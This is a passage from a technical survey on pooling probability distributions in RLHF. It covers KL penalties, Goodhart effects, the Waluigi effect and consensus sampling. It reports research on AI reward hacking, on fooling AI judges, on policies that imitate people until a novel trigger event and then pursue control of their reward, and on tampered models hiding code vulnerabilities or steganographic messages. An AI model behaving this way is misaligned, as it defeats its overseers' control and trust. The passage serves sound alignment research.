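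His example has a central agent, two other agents and three responses, X, Y and Z. The central agent's rewards for these responses are 6, 0 and 0.3, and each of the other agents has rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5. The central agent receives a quarter of the network's long-run attention, and all three agents use the same β.

| Reference | Challenger | Where the agents end |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Each at its own distribution |
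| Pooled | Fixed | All on X |
| Fixed | Pooled | At different mixtures |
| Pooled | Pooled | All on Y |

With a pooled reference and a fixed challenger, the agents converge on the response with the highest attention-weighted reward. This is X, which scores 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, while Y scores 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. When the challenger is pooled as well, only win rates matter. The central agent prefers X to Y with a probability of almost 1, which is about 0.5 above an even chance, so it contributes about 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 to X. The other two agents prefer Y with a probability of 0.73, which is 0.23 above an even chance, so together they contribute about 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17 to Y, and Y wins.

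The first rule is easy to manipulate because an agent can win by scaling up its rewards. X wins because the central agent's reward for it is above 3. More generally, each agent's weight is its share of attention divided by its β, so agents with a weak penalty get extra influence. In another variant, the central agent never updates and ignores the others, who end up giving 71% to X and 26% to Y even though they prefer Y.

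Vojnović tested the rule with a pooled reference and a fixed challenger on three copies of a small language model, each trained towards a different human-rated quality. Among prompts where weighted and unweighted rewards pointed to different responses, the copies' logarithmic pool favoured the predicted response 94% of the time in one configuration and 93% in another after 25 rounds. The test compared only two given responses per prompt, so it does not show what the models would write freely.

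With a pooled reference, the central agent gets either everything or nothing under each rule, rather than a share proportional to its quarter of the attention. Fixed references preserve the disagreement, but only because the agents end up with different models.

### Minority shares in a linear pool

The linear pool counts each group's probabilities in proportion to the group's size. Suppose 60% of annotators give answer A a probability of 0.90, answer B 0.01 and a compromise 0.09, while the other 40% swap the figures for A and B. The linear pool gives A 54%, B 37% and the compromise 9%. The logarithmic pool with the same weights gives them 50%, 20% and 30%. Compared with the linear pool, it nearly halves the probability of the minority's answer and more than triples that of the compromise, which both groups find tolerable. The linear pool also preserves marginalisation, so the total share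 of a minority's opinion does not depend on how many phrasings it has.

Linear pooling also preserves harmful answers. If 2% of annotators are almost certain to favour an answer that everyone else gives a one-in-a-million chance, the linear pool produces it about 20,000 times in a million responses, and the logarithmic pool produces it about twice. These rates depend only on the probabilities, so they are the same whether the 2% want instructions for a weapon or advice that follows their religion.

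A developer can separate the two cases by filtering out unacceptable responses and then pooling the rest linearly. In the three-response example with equal weights, removing the harmful answer from the linear pool leaves 65% for the useful answer and 35% for the refusal. The threshold in MARA is similar, but MARA then gives every acceptable response the same probability, whatever share of people prefer it. If the filter wrongly classes a minority opinion as harmful, that opinion's probability drops to zero.

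## When the base model fails to rule out bad behaviour

The RLHF optimum is proportional to p(y) exp(r(y)/β), so a response that the base model never gives keeps zero probability whatever its reward. This veto is the main reason to hope that a KL penalty protects against a faulty reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, introduces the penalty for this purpose, because a model that maximises only the learned reward may exploit errors in that reward.

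In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a developer who wants the tuned model π to stay close to trusted people but has only a base model p that imitates them. Suppose a trusted person never deletes backups, and p deletes them 1% of the time. Pretraining minimises KL(person‖p), which is only 0.01, so p is an excellent imitation by this measure. If π copies p exactly, KL(π‖p) is 0, but KL(π‖person) is infinite because π sometimes does something the person never does.

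Total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, would be a worse safeguard. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the measured reward, even if the imitation is perfect.

### What a bad hypothesis costs

Cohen and colleagues study a base model that imitates people by Bayesian prediction. It holds many hypotheses about how the people choose their actions, gives each a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes more actions. To predict, it averages the hypotheses' predictions with these weights. The base model is therefore a linear pool,

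p(y) = w₁p₁(y) + w₂p₂(y) + …,

where y is now a whole sequence of actions. A linear pool has no veto, so it gives some probability to anything that any remaining hypothesis allows.

Let b be a hypothesis under which the people would start to behave badly, and let w be its current weight. None of the other terms in the sum is negative, so p(y) ≥ w b(y) for every y. Hence log[b(y)/p(y)] ≤ log(1/w), and averaging over sequences from b gives

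KL(b‖p) ≤ log(1/w).

If a tuned model follows b from now on, its KL divergence from the base model over the rest of the episode is at most log(1/w), however long the episode. For w = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, this bound is 20 × 0.693 = 13.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

The loss stops growing because the pool's weights shift with context, as they do after supervised finetuning. Suppose b gives silence probability 1 at every step, and all the other hypotheses give it probability 1/2. The first 20 silent steps add 13.2 nats of loss, and by then b has half the weight. All later steps together add only 0.7 nats. Without b in the pool, the loss would be 0.69 nats per step, or 693 nats over 1,000 steps.

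RLHF multiplies this penalty by β. At β = 0.1, the penalty is at most 1.4 units of reward, so following b beats staying with the base model whenever doing so adds more than 1.4 to the total reward.

### A policy that waits for something new

This would matter little if every bad hypothesis had a tiny weight. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in the hypothesis's program. This scheme, Solomonoff induction, is a formal version of Occam's razor.

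Suppose trusted people have chosen all the actions so far, and an event E now happens for the first time. Pick any level of measured utility below the highest achievable one. The theorem states that some policy exceeds this level at a KL divergence from the imitator of less than Δ × 0.693 nats, where

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d.

K stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. U is the utility function, u is the target level multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. (The published statement divides by log 2, but the proof multiplies by it.)

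The proof takes any program in the imitator's collection and adds an instruction: if E has happened, search for a policy that reaches the target and follow it. The modified program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original. Because E had never happened, both programs predicted all the past data equally well, and the ratio of their weights is unchanged. Every program has a modified version like this, so together the modified versions hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, which makes the log(1/w) bound at most Δ bits.

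The amount of training data does not appear in Δ. More data only reduces the number of simple events that have yet to occur, and does so very slowly. The complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One example is a clock reaching a round number for the first time. A policy can imitate people until the event occurs without using any of its KL budget, then use the whole budget.

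Cohen and colleagues worry about this because near-maximal reward may be available only to an agent that seizes control of its own reward signal. They prove that a suitable policy exists, but training would still have to find it. They also don't give a value for Δ. If it were 1,000 bits, the policy could need a budget of up to 693 nats, and a much smaller budget might prevent it.

### A teacher who says nothing

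To look for the same pattern in practice, they used Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. Another model scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the teacher received this score as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune because the agent either ignored it after finding a rewarding strategy or learned nothing. The researchers instead gave the agent a KL(π‖p) budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode. At each token, the agent sampled from a linear pool of the base model and a learned distribution, with a mixing weight that kept it within budget. The researchers trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward.

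The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent turns leave room for many replies. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early on to establish mutual silence, which then took almost none to maintain. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. A budget of 10 nats was not enough to force silence throughout. When the episode was twice as long, the 20-nat agents left an even larger share of their turns empty, although their budget per token had halved.

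GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the agent named first.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A budget of 10 nats is enough to reproduce any behaviour found in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly ignore a student in even that many real conversations, so they infer that Mixtral overestimates how often this happens. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Silence is also simple for reasons unrelated to reward, so the experiment did not test the theorem's premise that near-optimal policies tend to be simple.

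### An imitator that asks for help

They propose changing the base model. The pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, is designed to underestimate the probability of each action and, with the remaining probability, to ask a human for help.

The imitator ranks its hypotheses by weight. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. Each action then gets the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it. If one kept hypothesis gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the other gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the imitator uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time.

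Normalising these minimums would give the lowest-probability rule from Park and colleagues' family of pools, but it would also raise the first action's probability to 0.625, more than the second hypothesis assigns it. Without normalisation, as long as the imitator keeps the true description of the demonstrator, it never gives an action more probability than that description does, so it gives probability zero to anything the demonstrator would never do. The KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as the divergence from the demonstrator, so a KL budget measured from the imitator also holds for the demonstrator.

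The true description must be among the hypotheses. If its prior weight is w, setting α below δw keeps it in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. For w = 2⁻²⁰ and δ = 1%, α must be below about one in a hundred million. The imitator therefore has to consider very unlikely hypotheses, each of which can trigger requests for help.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also proved that the cubes of the probabilities of making these requests have a finite sum over all time. Requests therefore become rare but may never stop. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the condition and still produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator for a realistic set of hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues mention using several models as an approximation, but hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the models might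 all miss the same possibility. A later section describes another method that abstains when its sources disagree.

### Unlimited reward at almost no divergence

The veto can also fail when the base model makes bad responses as rare as they should be. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as the sum of a response's real value and an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

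The result depends on how often extreme errors occur. A reward is heavy-tailed under the base model if the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with positive t. For example, suppose this probability is x⁻³ for x above 1. Suppose also that we make rewards above some threshold more likely, without changing the model's relative probabilities on either side of the threshold.

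| Threshold | Base probability above it | New probability | Gain in average reward | KL(π‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 150 | 0.003 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,500 | 0.00005 |

If the base model produces extreme responses with probability q and the new policy produces them with probability a, the divergence is roughly a log(a/q). Raising the threshold for an extreme response increases the logarithm slowly, while the reward from each such response grows in proportion to the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the base model. If real value is light-tailed, its average approaches the base model's as the divergence approaches zero, so all of the gain in reward is error.

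The pooling formula breaks down in the same case. Its normaliser is

Z = Σ p(y) exp(r(y)/β),

the average of exp(r/β) under the base model. With a heavy-tailed reward this is infinite for every β, so p(y) exp(r(y)/β) cannot become a distribution and no pool exists. The RLHF objective has no maximum either, since its upper limit is β log Z. Some light tails cause trouble too. If the probability of a reward above x is e^(−x), Z is finite only for β above 1.

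Language models write texts of limited length, so the number of possible responses is finite and so is Z. But a few strange texts can still dominate Z. For example, at β = 0.1, a text with a base probability of 10⁻¹⁸ becomes more likely than a response with a base probability near one if its reward is more than 4.1 higher.

### How heavy the tails are

Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the chat model Llama 2. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, for Pythia on random strings and for Starling on Llama 2's texts. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random strings were light-tailed.

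Samples of this size reveal little about texts as rare as one in a billion, so the researchers also searched for high-reward strings with a method designed for attacking language models. The best string scored 2.24, about 2.57 above Llama's average, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise the average reward by only 0.026. In the RLHF optimum, this string would outweigh ordinary text only at a β below about 0.002. The veto therefore works well against this string, but the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

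Light tails help if the errors are also independent of real value. For example, if real value and error are independent normal variables with variances of 1 and 4 respectively, the optimum raises the average real value by 1/β and the average error by 4/β. Four fifths of the measured gain is error, but the real gain grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Independence is the weaker assumption. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gao and others in which real quality fell as optimisation continued, and they suspect that high-error responses tend to have low value. Adapting an example of theirs, let real value be normal with a variance of 1, and let errors with a variance of 4 affect only responses whose value is between −1 and 1. Selecting ever higher measured rewards then picks almost only responses in that range, and their average real value approaches 1 and goes no higher. (Kwa and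 colleagues give the limit as 0.)

### Bounded rewards and early stopping

If no reward exceeds R, then Z is at most exp(R/β), and a pool always exists. Wang and colleagues' transformed reward has such a bound because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. But a bound can misrepresent the goal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a trading agent with clipped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

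Bounded rewards can still be wrong about rare responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. In a version with 100 comparisons, the base model gives a safe response half the time and each of two rare responses 0.5% of the time. The safe response has a reward of 0.5, while one rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0. The developer can learn which is which only from the data. About one data set in seven contains neither rare response, so the developer may fit a reward that swaps their values. RLHF or DPO at β = 0.1 would then give the worthless response a probability of 60%.

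Stopping early avoids some of this damage. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on summarising forum posts, DPO did best after about half a pass through the data and then got worse. But to stop at the right time, a developer needs a more reliable measure of quality than the reward. A short reinforcement learning run is also unlikely to sample a glitch that appears once in 10¹⁸ attempts, though it would soon sample one that appears once in 1,000.

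### Penalties that grow faster

The chi-squared divergence depends on the average of the ratio π(y)/p(y) instead of its logarithm, so it penalizes making a rare response common far more than KL(π‖p) does. Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty in DPO. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the combined penalty lets π exceed p by a factor of roughly 11 at most, while the KL penalty alone allows a factor of about 22,000. In the example above, the combined penalty gives the worthless response 3% instead of 60%, and the safe response gets 93%. With the KL penalty alone, the safe response gets at most 83%, whatever the value of β.

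They compared the two methods on the summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Win rate, DPO | Win rate with chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The methods are about equal at the usual setting (first row). The chi-squared penalty mainly helps when β is small or training is long.

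Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also recommend chi-squared, but apply it to the situations an agent reaches as well as the actions it takes. They assume only that the measured and true rewards correlate under the base model's behaviour, and derive a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose and RLHF, penalising divergence from the base model's distribution of situations and actions gave better true reward than penalising divergence in actions alone. Chi-squared was usually less sensitive than KL to the strength of the penalty.

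A stricter option is to cap the ratio π(y)/p(y), as Kwa and Thomas's forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* mentions. Suppose a bad behaviour comes only from a hypothesis of weight 2⁻²⁰, so its base probability is about one in a million. A cap of 100 keeps it below 1 in 10,000, while a KL budget of log 100, or 4.6 nats, would allow it up to 38% of the time. But the cap restricts good changes just as tightly. Making each of 100 tokens 10% more likely multiplies the probability of the whole response by almost 14,000, which is far above the cap.

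### Reward hacking in recent experiments

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested a family of penalties, the Rényi divergences, that includes both kinds. The order-1 divergence is the KL divergence, and the order-2 divergence is the logarithm of the average ratio π/p under π. With a limit on the order-2 divergence, the optimum is generally proportional to p(y) × max(r(y) − t, 0) for some threshold t. This optimum exists whenever the reward has a finite variance under p. The x⁻³ example meets this condition, although the RLHF optimum does not exist there.

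One experiment used GRPO at β = 1 to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a small reward model for training and a stronger one as a stand-in for real quality. Public reward models usually look light-tailed, so rewards were raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping their signs, to make the tails heavier. Under the KL penalty, the training reward kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Under penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's score rose and levelled off.

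In a second experiment, the heavy tails arose without that transformation. The policy sent token sequences directly to a public reward model and learned to exploit meaningless ones. An independent score again rose and then fell under the KL penalty, but stayed near its peak under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. The Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the same β imposes a stronger penalty at higher orders. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the stronger penalty, which a larger β could also provide with KL.

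Other recent studies find that KL penalties reduce reward hacking but limit what training can achieve. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports this for language models, and *iADD* (2026) for image generators. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards regions where small changes to the model barely affect the objective, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty in RLHF and on mathematics problems, where it also kept the model from fooling an AI judge. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues for correcting the reward, since a KL penalty only limits how far a model can follow a wrong one.

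The penalty can even preserve reward hacking. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training with a checker that accepts some wrong answers along with the right ones. All accepted answers earn the same reward, so the KL penalty keeps right and wrong answers among them in the base model's proportions. In one setting, training had shifted probability towards the right answers, and raising β to 0.3 undid the shift and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In another, wrong answers displaced the right ones and accuracy fell to zero, so keeping the base model's proportions would have been better.

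## A theory of models as pools of subagents

Cohen and colleagues treat a base model as a linear pool of hypotheses about the people it imitates. Lee and colleagues instead model a neural network as a logarithmic pool of subagents, each of which is a probability distribution over the same outcomes. They prove that all the subagents can be better off in the pool than alone if the pooling is logarithmic, but not if it is linear. They also use the framework to explain why making a chatbot friendlier might strengthen a hostile persona.

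### Welfare in a pool

In this theory, a member's utility for an outcome o is log Pᵢ(o), the log-probability that the member gives it. Lee and colleagues chose this utility because language models learn by maximising the log-probability of their training text. A member's welfare is its average utility over the outcomes that occur. These follow Pᵢ if the member acts alone and the pooled distribution P if it joins a group, so its gain from joining is

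Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o).

Part of the case for the logarithmic rule comes from welfare economics, which usually combines utilities by taking a weighted sum. Applying the softmax to a weighted sum of the log Pᵢ gives the logarithmic pool. The rest of the case is that this rule can benefit everybody, whereas linear pooling cannot. (This is a different property from unanimity preservation, which concerns members who already agree.)

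Suppose two members both favour one outcome, and each also likes a second outcome that the other gives a one-in-a-million probability. The table shows their equal-weight pools, with rounded probabilities.

| | Member 1 alone | Member 2 alone | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared outcome | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.998 |
| Member 1's alternative | 0.4 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Member 2's alternative | 10⁻⁶ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
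| Welfare of each member | −0.673 | −0.673 | −3.253 | −0.525 |

Under the logarithmic pool, the shared outcome occurs nearly every time, so each member loses its alternative but also almost never gets the outcome it dislikes. The linear pool amounts to picking a member at random and letting it decide. For each member, 20% of outcomes then have a utility of −13.8, which alone lowers its welfare by 2.76.

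### Why linear pools and two-outcome pools fail

The gain can also be written as

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ),

where H is the entropy. A linear pool of distinct members always has more entropy than its members have on average, because mixing distributions spreads out the probability. The KL divergence is never negative. The weighted average of the gains is therefore below zero, and at least one member must lose.

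With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling fails too. If member i gives the first outcome a probability of xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the gain simplifies to

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) log[xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)].

A member gains only if the pool gives that member's more likely outcome a higher probability than the member does. The pool's probability always lies between those of its two members, so at most one of them can gain. For example, if two members assign an outcome probabilities of 60% and 90%, their equal-weight logarithmic pool assigns it 79%. The first member gains 0.08 and the second loses 0.25.

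Lee and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, for any number of members and any positive weights, there is a set of members who all gain. Their construction resembles the table, in that the members share one favourite and each has a private alternative. The weights still matter for a given set of members. If member 1 in the table had 90% of the weight, member 2's welfare would fall to −2.57.

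For some groups of members, any choice of positive weights leaves somebody worse off. Suppose three members each assign 98% probability to a different outcome and 1% to each of the other two. Their equal-weight pool is uniform, which lowers each member's welfare from −0.11 to −3.08, and any other positive weights also leave at least one member worse off.

### What the welfare measure rewards

A member's welfare is highest when its most likely outcome always occurs. A member that suggests tea 60% of the time and coffee 40% would therefore be best off if the pool suggested only tea. This is a strange result if the 60:40 split is itself the goal, as it would be for a model meant to reflect a divided population. If welfare instead measured how closely the pool matched the member's own distribution, every member would be best off alone, and none could gain from joining a group.

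The earlier example of a useful answer, a refusal and a harmful answer, with p = (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) and h = (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), shows that the result depends heavily on concentration.

| Welfare of | Alone | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model p | −0.898 | −1.147 | −1.038 | −0.766 |
| Feedback h | −0.742 | −1.305 | −0.959 | −0.729 |

Both members lose welfare under the equal-weight logarithmic pool and gain welfare under the multiplicative pool, which is the RLHF optimum at β = 1. In general, raising a logarithmic pool to a power above one, as RLHF does, increases its members' weighted average welfare. By this measure, the best pool would always produce a single outcome. The softmax in the derivation of the logarithmic rule prevents this, but the softmax does not follow from the welfare measure.

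The theorem against linear pooling also depends on using log Pᵢ as the utility. Before adopting this utility, Lee and colleagues give an example in which utilities are separate from probabilities. Each member is nearly certain to produce one outcome but values only the next member's outcome. The equal-weight logarithmic and linear pools are both uniform in this example, so linear pooling benefits every member as much as logarithmic pooling does.

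Training gives only limited support for this utility. Pretraining changes the model to give a fixed text a higher log-probability, whereas the welfare calculation keeps the member fixed and changes the outcomes to suit it. A network can be very good at predicting text without having parts that benefit from such changes in outcomes.

### Many possible sets of subagents

Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution P without zeros can be written as a logarithmic pool of any chosen number of distinct members, with any weights as long as at least two are positive. One can choose all but one of the members freely and then construct the last so that the pool equals P. For example, if there are two members with equal weights and one is Q, the other is proportional to P²/Q.

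The base model in the three-response example is therefore an equal-weight pool of a villain with probabilities (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) and a near-saint with probabilities of about (0.960, 0.027, 0.013). Many other pairs pool to the same base model, including some in which neither member is especially harmful, so finding a villain in one decomposition is not evidence of what is inside the network.

Requiring every member to gain would exclude this villain, whose welfare falls from −0.39 to −2.13. But the requirement never narrows the possible decompositions to one, because small changes to the members can offset each other, leaving the pool unchanged while every member still gains.

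The answer also depends on how finely one divides the network. Replacing a member with subagents that pool to it leaves the overall distribution unchanged, but the subagents need not gain when the member does. In the two-member table, member 1 is approximately an equal-weight pool of (0.2, 0.8, 0) and (0.9, 0.1, 0), with tiny probabilities in place of the zeros. Member 1 gains from the pool, but its first subagent falls from −0.50 to −1.62.

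In *When Do Transformer Components Compose?*, Ren, Lee and Kondor avoided some of this freedom by using the actual components of a trained network. They divided the components into groups and called a division feasible if no group had a negative gain. Random sampling easily found feasible divisions in Llama 3.1 8B, rarely found them in Pythia 1.4B and never found them in Gemma 2 2B. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, found a feasible division in all but one of the trained cases.

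Feasibility collapsed when Ren and colleagues scrambled the parameters, so the gain measures something that networks learn. They leave open whether the gain reflects subagents or some other kind of coherence. Differences in how concentrated the predictions are could explain part of the result. No member can gain from a uniform pool, so a scrambled network with close to uniform predictions would have few feasible divisions, whether or not the trained network contained anything like subagents.

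### The Waluigi effect

Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, describes the idea that training a language model to have a desirable trait makes the opposite trait easier to elicit. The effect is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of the Nintendo character Luigi. Nardo gives the example of a chatbot prompted to denounce croissants. Texts often mention a rule because somebody breaks it, so the chatbot's character may sincerely hate croissants or may be a croissant-lover pretending to hate them. Stories also tend to pair heroes with their opposites. In addition, once a model has a detailed description of one character, reversing it takes little extra information.

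Nardo conjectures that long conversations tend to end with the opposed character, a pretender who can be polite or rude. The sincere character is never rude, so a single rude line rules it out, while the pretender remains possible after any number of polite lines. This argument treats the model as a linear pool of characters, whose weights follow Bayes' rule as the text grows. A linear pool can produce a rude line even though the sincere character gives it zero probability, but a logarithmic pool could not. However, Nardo also writes at one point that the characters' logits are interpolated, which would make the pool logarithmic.

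A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* doubted that the argument works for an ideal Bayesian predictor. The commenter considered one source that produces random bits and another that produces only zeros. A single 1 rules out the second source, but every 0 doubles the odds in its favour. Polite lines are likewise evidence for the sincere character. If the pretender starts with half the weight and is rude in 10% of its lines, its weight falls to 0.5% after 50 polite lines. About half of all conversations would then settle on the sincere character. Nardo's conclusion holds only if the pretender can stay polite for a very long time without its politeness counting as evidence of sincerity.

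Lee and colleagues offer a different explanation based on a logarithmic pool with fixed members and adjustable weights. If the weights wᵢ change by small amounts Δwᵢ that sum to zero, log P(o) changes by approximately

Σ Δwᵢvᵢ(o),

where vᵢ(o) is log Pᵢ(o) minus its average under P. A member is opposed to Luigi, the benevolent persona, if its vᵢ has a negative covariance with Luigi's under P. All other members count as aligned.

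Let s be the root mean square of Luigi's v. If Luigi's weight rises by δ, the root-mean-square change in log P must stay below a limit ε, and δs is greater than ε, then other weight changes must offset part of Luigi's increase. The offset can come from opposed members gaining weight or aligned members losing it. The sizes of these weight changes, each multiplied by the size of that member's covariance with Luigi, must sum to at least s(δs − ε), apart from a small error.

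For example, suppose Luigi's log-odds of a friendly reply are 4, a neutral member's are 0 and Waluigi's are −4. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the pool's log-odds are 1.6, so 83% of replies are friendly. If Luigi's weight rises to 0.6 and the rate of friendly replies must not change, Waluigi's weight has to double to 0.2 and the neutral member's has to fall to 0.2. But if the pool also contained a second friendly member, Luigi's extra weight could come from that member and Waluigi's weight could stay the same.

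Lee and colleagues conclude that Waluigi's weight must rise if Waluigi is the only opposed member and no aligned member loses weight. This case cannot occur, because Luigi's weight has risen and no other aligned member's has fallen, so Waluigi's would have to fall for the weights to keep summing to one. The conclusion holds if only exactly neutral members lose weight, as in the example, but Lee and colleagues count neutral members as aligned.

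The result also depends on the limit on change. The paper justifies this limit by proving that if a distribution has a decomposition in which every member gains, all sufficiently similar distributions have one too. That proof keeps the weights fixed and changes the members, the reverse of what the Waluigi theorem does. It also doesn't show that larger changes would rule out such a decomposition. A KL penalty is a more natural reason for a limit, but developers train a friendly persona in order to change behaviour. In the example, 92% of replies would be friendly if Luigi took its extra weight from Waluigi.

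The theorem assumes that the model's replies stay nearly the same even when Waluigi's weight rises. To explain why hostility becomes easier to elicit, the theory would also need to describe how prompts change the weights. Weights shift with context automatically in a linear pool but not in a logarithmic one.

Lee and colleagues call the effect an empirical phenomenon and cite forum posts, a newsletter and research on prompts that give a model a persona. Such prompts can bring out harmful behaviour, but this does not show that training a benevolent persona made that behaviour easier to elicit. Nardo cites experiments by Perez and others in which models expressed a preference not to be shut down, but that preference is not the opposite of a trait the models were trained to have. A test of the theorem's prediction would compare how easily the same prompts elicit hostility before and after training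 a benevolent persona, while keeping the model's ordinary replies nearly the same.

### Eliciting the opposed persona and suppressing it

Lee and colleagues claim that a developer can reduce bad outcomes more by first bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it than by reinforcing Luigi alone. Suppose A is the set of bad outcomes. A small change ΔL in the log-probabilities changes the probability of A by approximately the covariance of ΔL with membership of A. If a developer can only change the members' weights, ΔL must be a combination of the vᵢ. The indicator of A is 1 for outcomes in A and 0 for all others. If the size of ΔL is at most ε, the largest possible reduction is ε times the length of the part of this indicator, minus its mean, that combinations of the vᵢ can reproduce.

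A new persona adds a direction, and the squared lengths add as in Pythagoras's theorem. Suppose bad outcomes have a probability of 1% and ε is 0.05. If the old personas capture 60% of the indicator's length, the largest possible reduction in that probability is 0.3 percentage points. A new persona that supplies the missing part, whose length is 0.8 of the indicator's, raises the reduction to 0.5 points, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

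A new benevolent persona would provide the same reduction as a malevolent one if it avoided exactly the outcomes the malevolent one favors, because a developer can add or subtract any direction. A persona that only combines existing ones adds no new direction, and the theorem's full version excludes this case. The calculation leaves out the drawbacks of the first step. Bringing out that malevolent persona uses some of the limited change allowed and makes bad outcomes more likely until the second step suppresses Waluigi.

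Ordinary finetuning may not have this restriction, because it adjusts the network's parameters directly and can move its distribution in directions that no combination of existing personas provides. Lee and colleagues call their analysis "a theoretical baseline" and describe "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as heuristic names for components of a probability model, which need not correspond to any identifiable persona or circuit in a trained network. The theorem therefore gives a developer no way to find the persona to elicit, and it is only weak evidence that deliberately eliciting a hostile persona would make a real model safer.

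## Consensus sampling when one distribution may be unsafe

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, look for a way to combine models that stays safe when one distribution in the pool comes from a model that somebody has tampered with, and nobody knows which one. They are most concerned about harms that inspecting the output cannot reliably reveal, such as a vulnerability planted in code or a message hidden in a picture (steganography).

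### How far one bad member can distort a pool

In a linear pool, each member contributes risk in proportion to its weight. If a member with half the weight always produces unsafe output, the pool produces unsafe output at least half the time, however safe the other members are.

A safe member of a logarithmic pool can suppress a harmful response by giving it a low probability, but an unsafe member can suppress all the other responses in the same way. The next table compares two attacks on an equal-weight pool whose safe member spreads its probability evenly over a million responses, one of them harmful. In the first attack, the unsafe member copies the safe one half the time and otherwise gives the harmful response. In the second, it always gives the harmful response. The normalised minimum assigns each response the lowest probability that any member gives it, then rescales the results to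 sum to 1.

| Rule | Harm if the unsafe member copies half the time | Harm if it never copies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 25% | 50% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.1% | 100% |
| Multiplicative pool | 50% | 100% |
| Normalised minimum | 0.0002% | 100% |
| Consensus sampling, three attempts | 0.0002% | 0.0003% |

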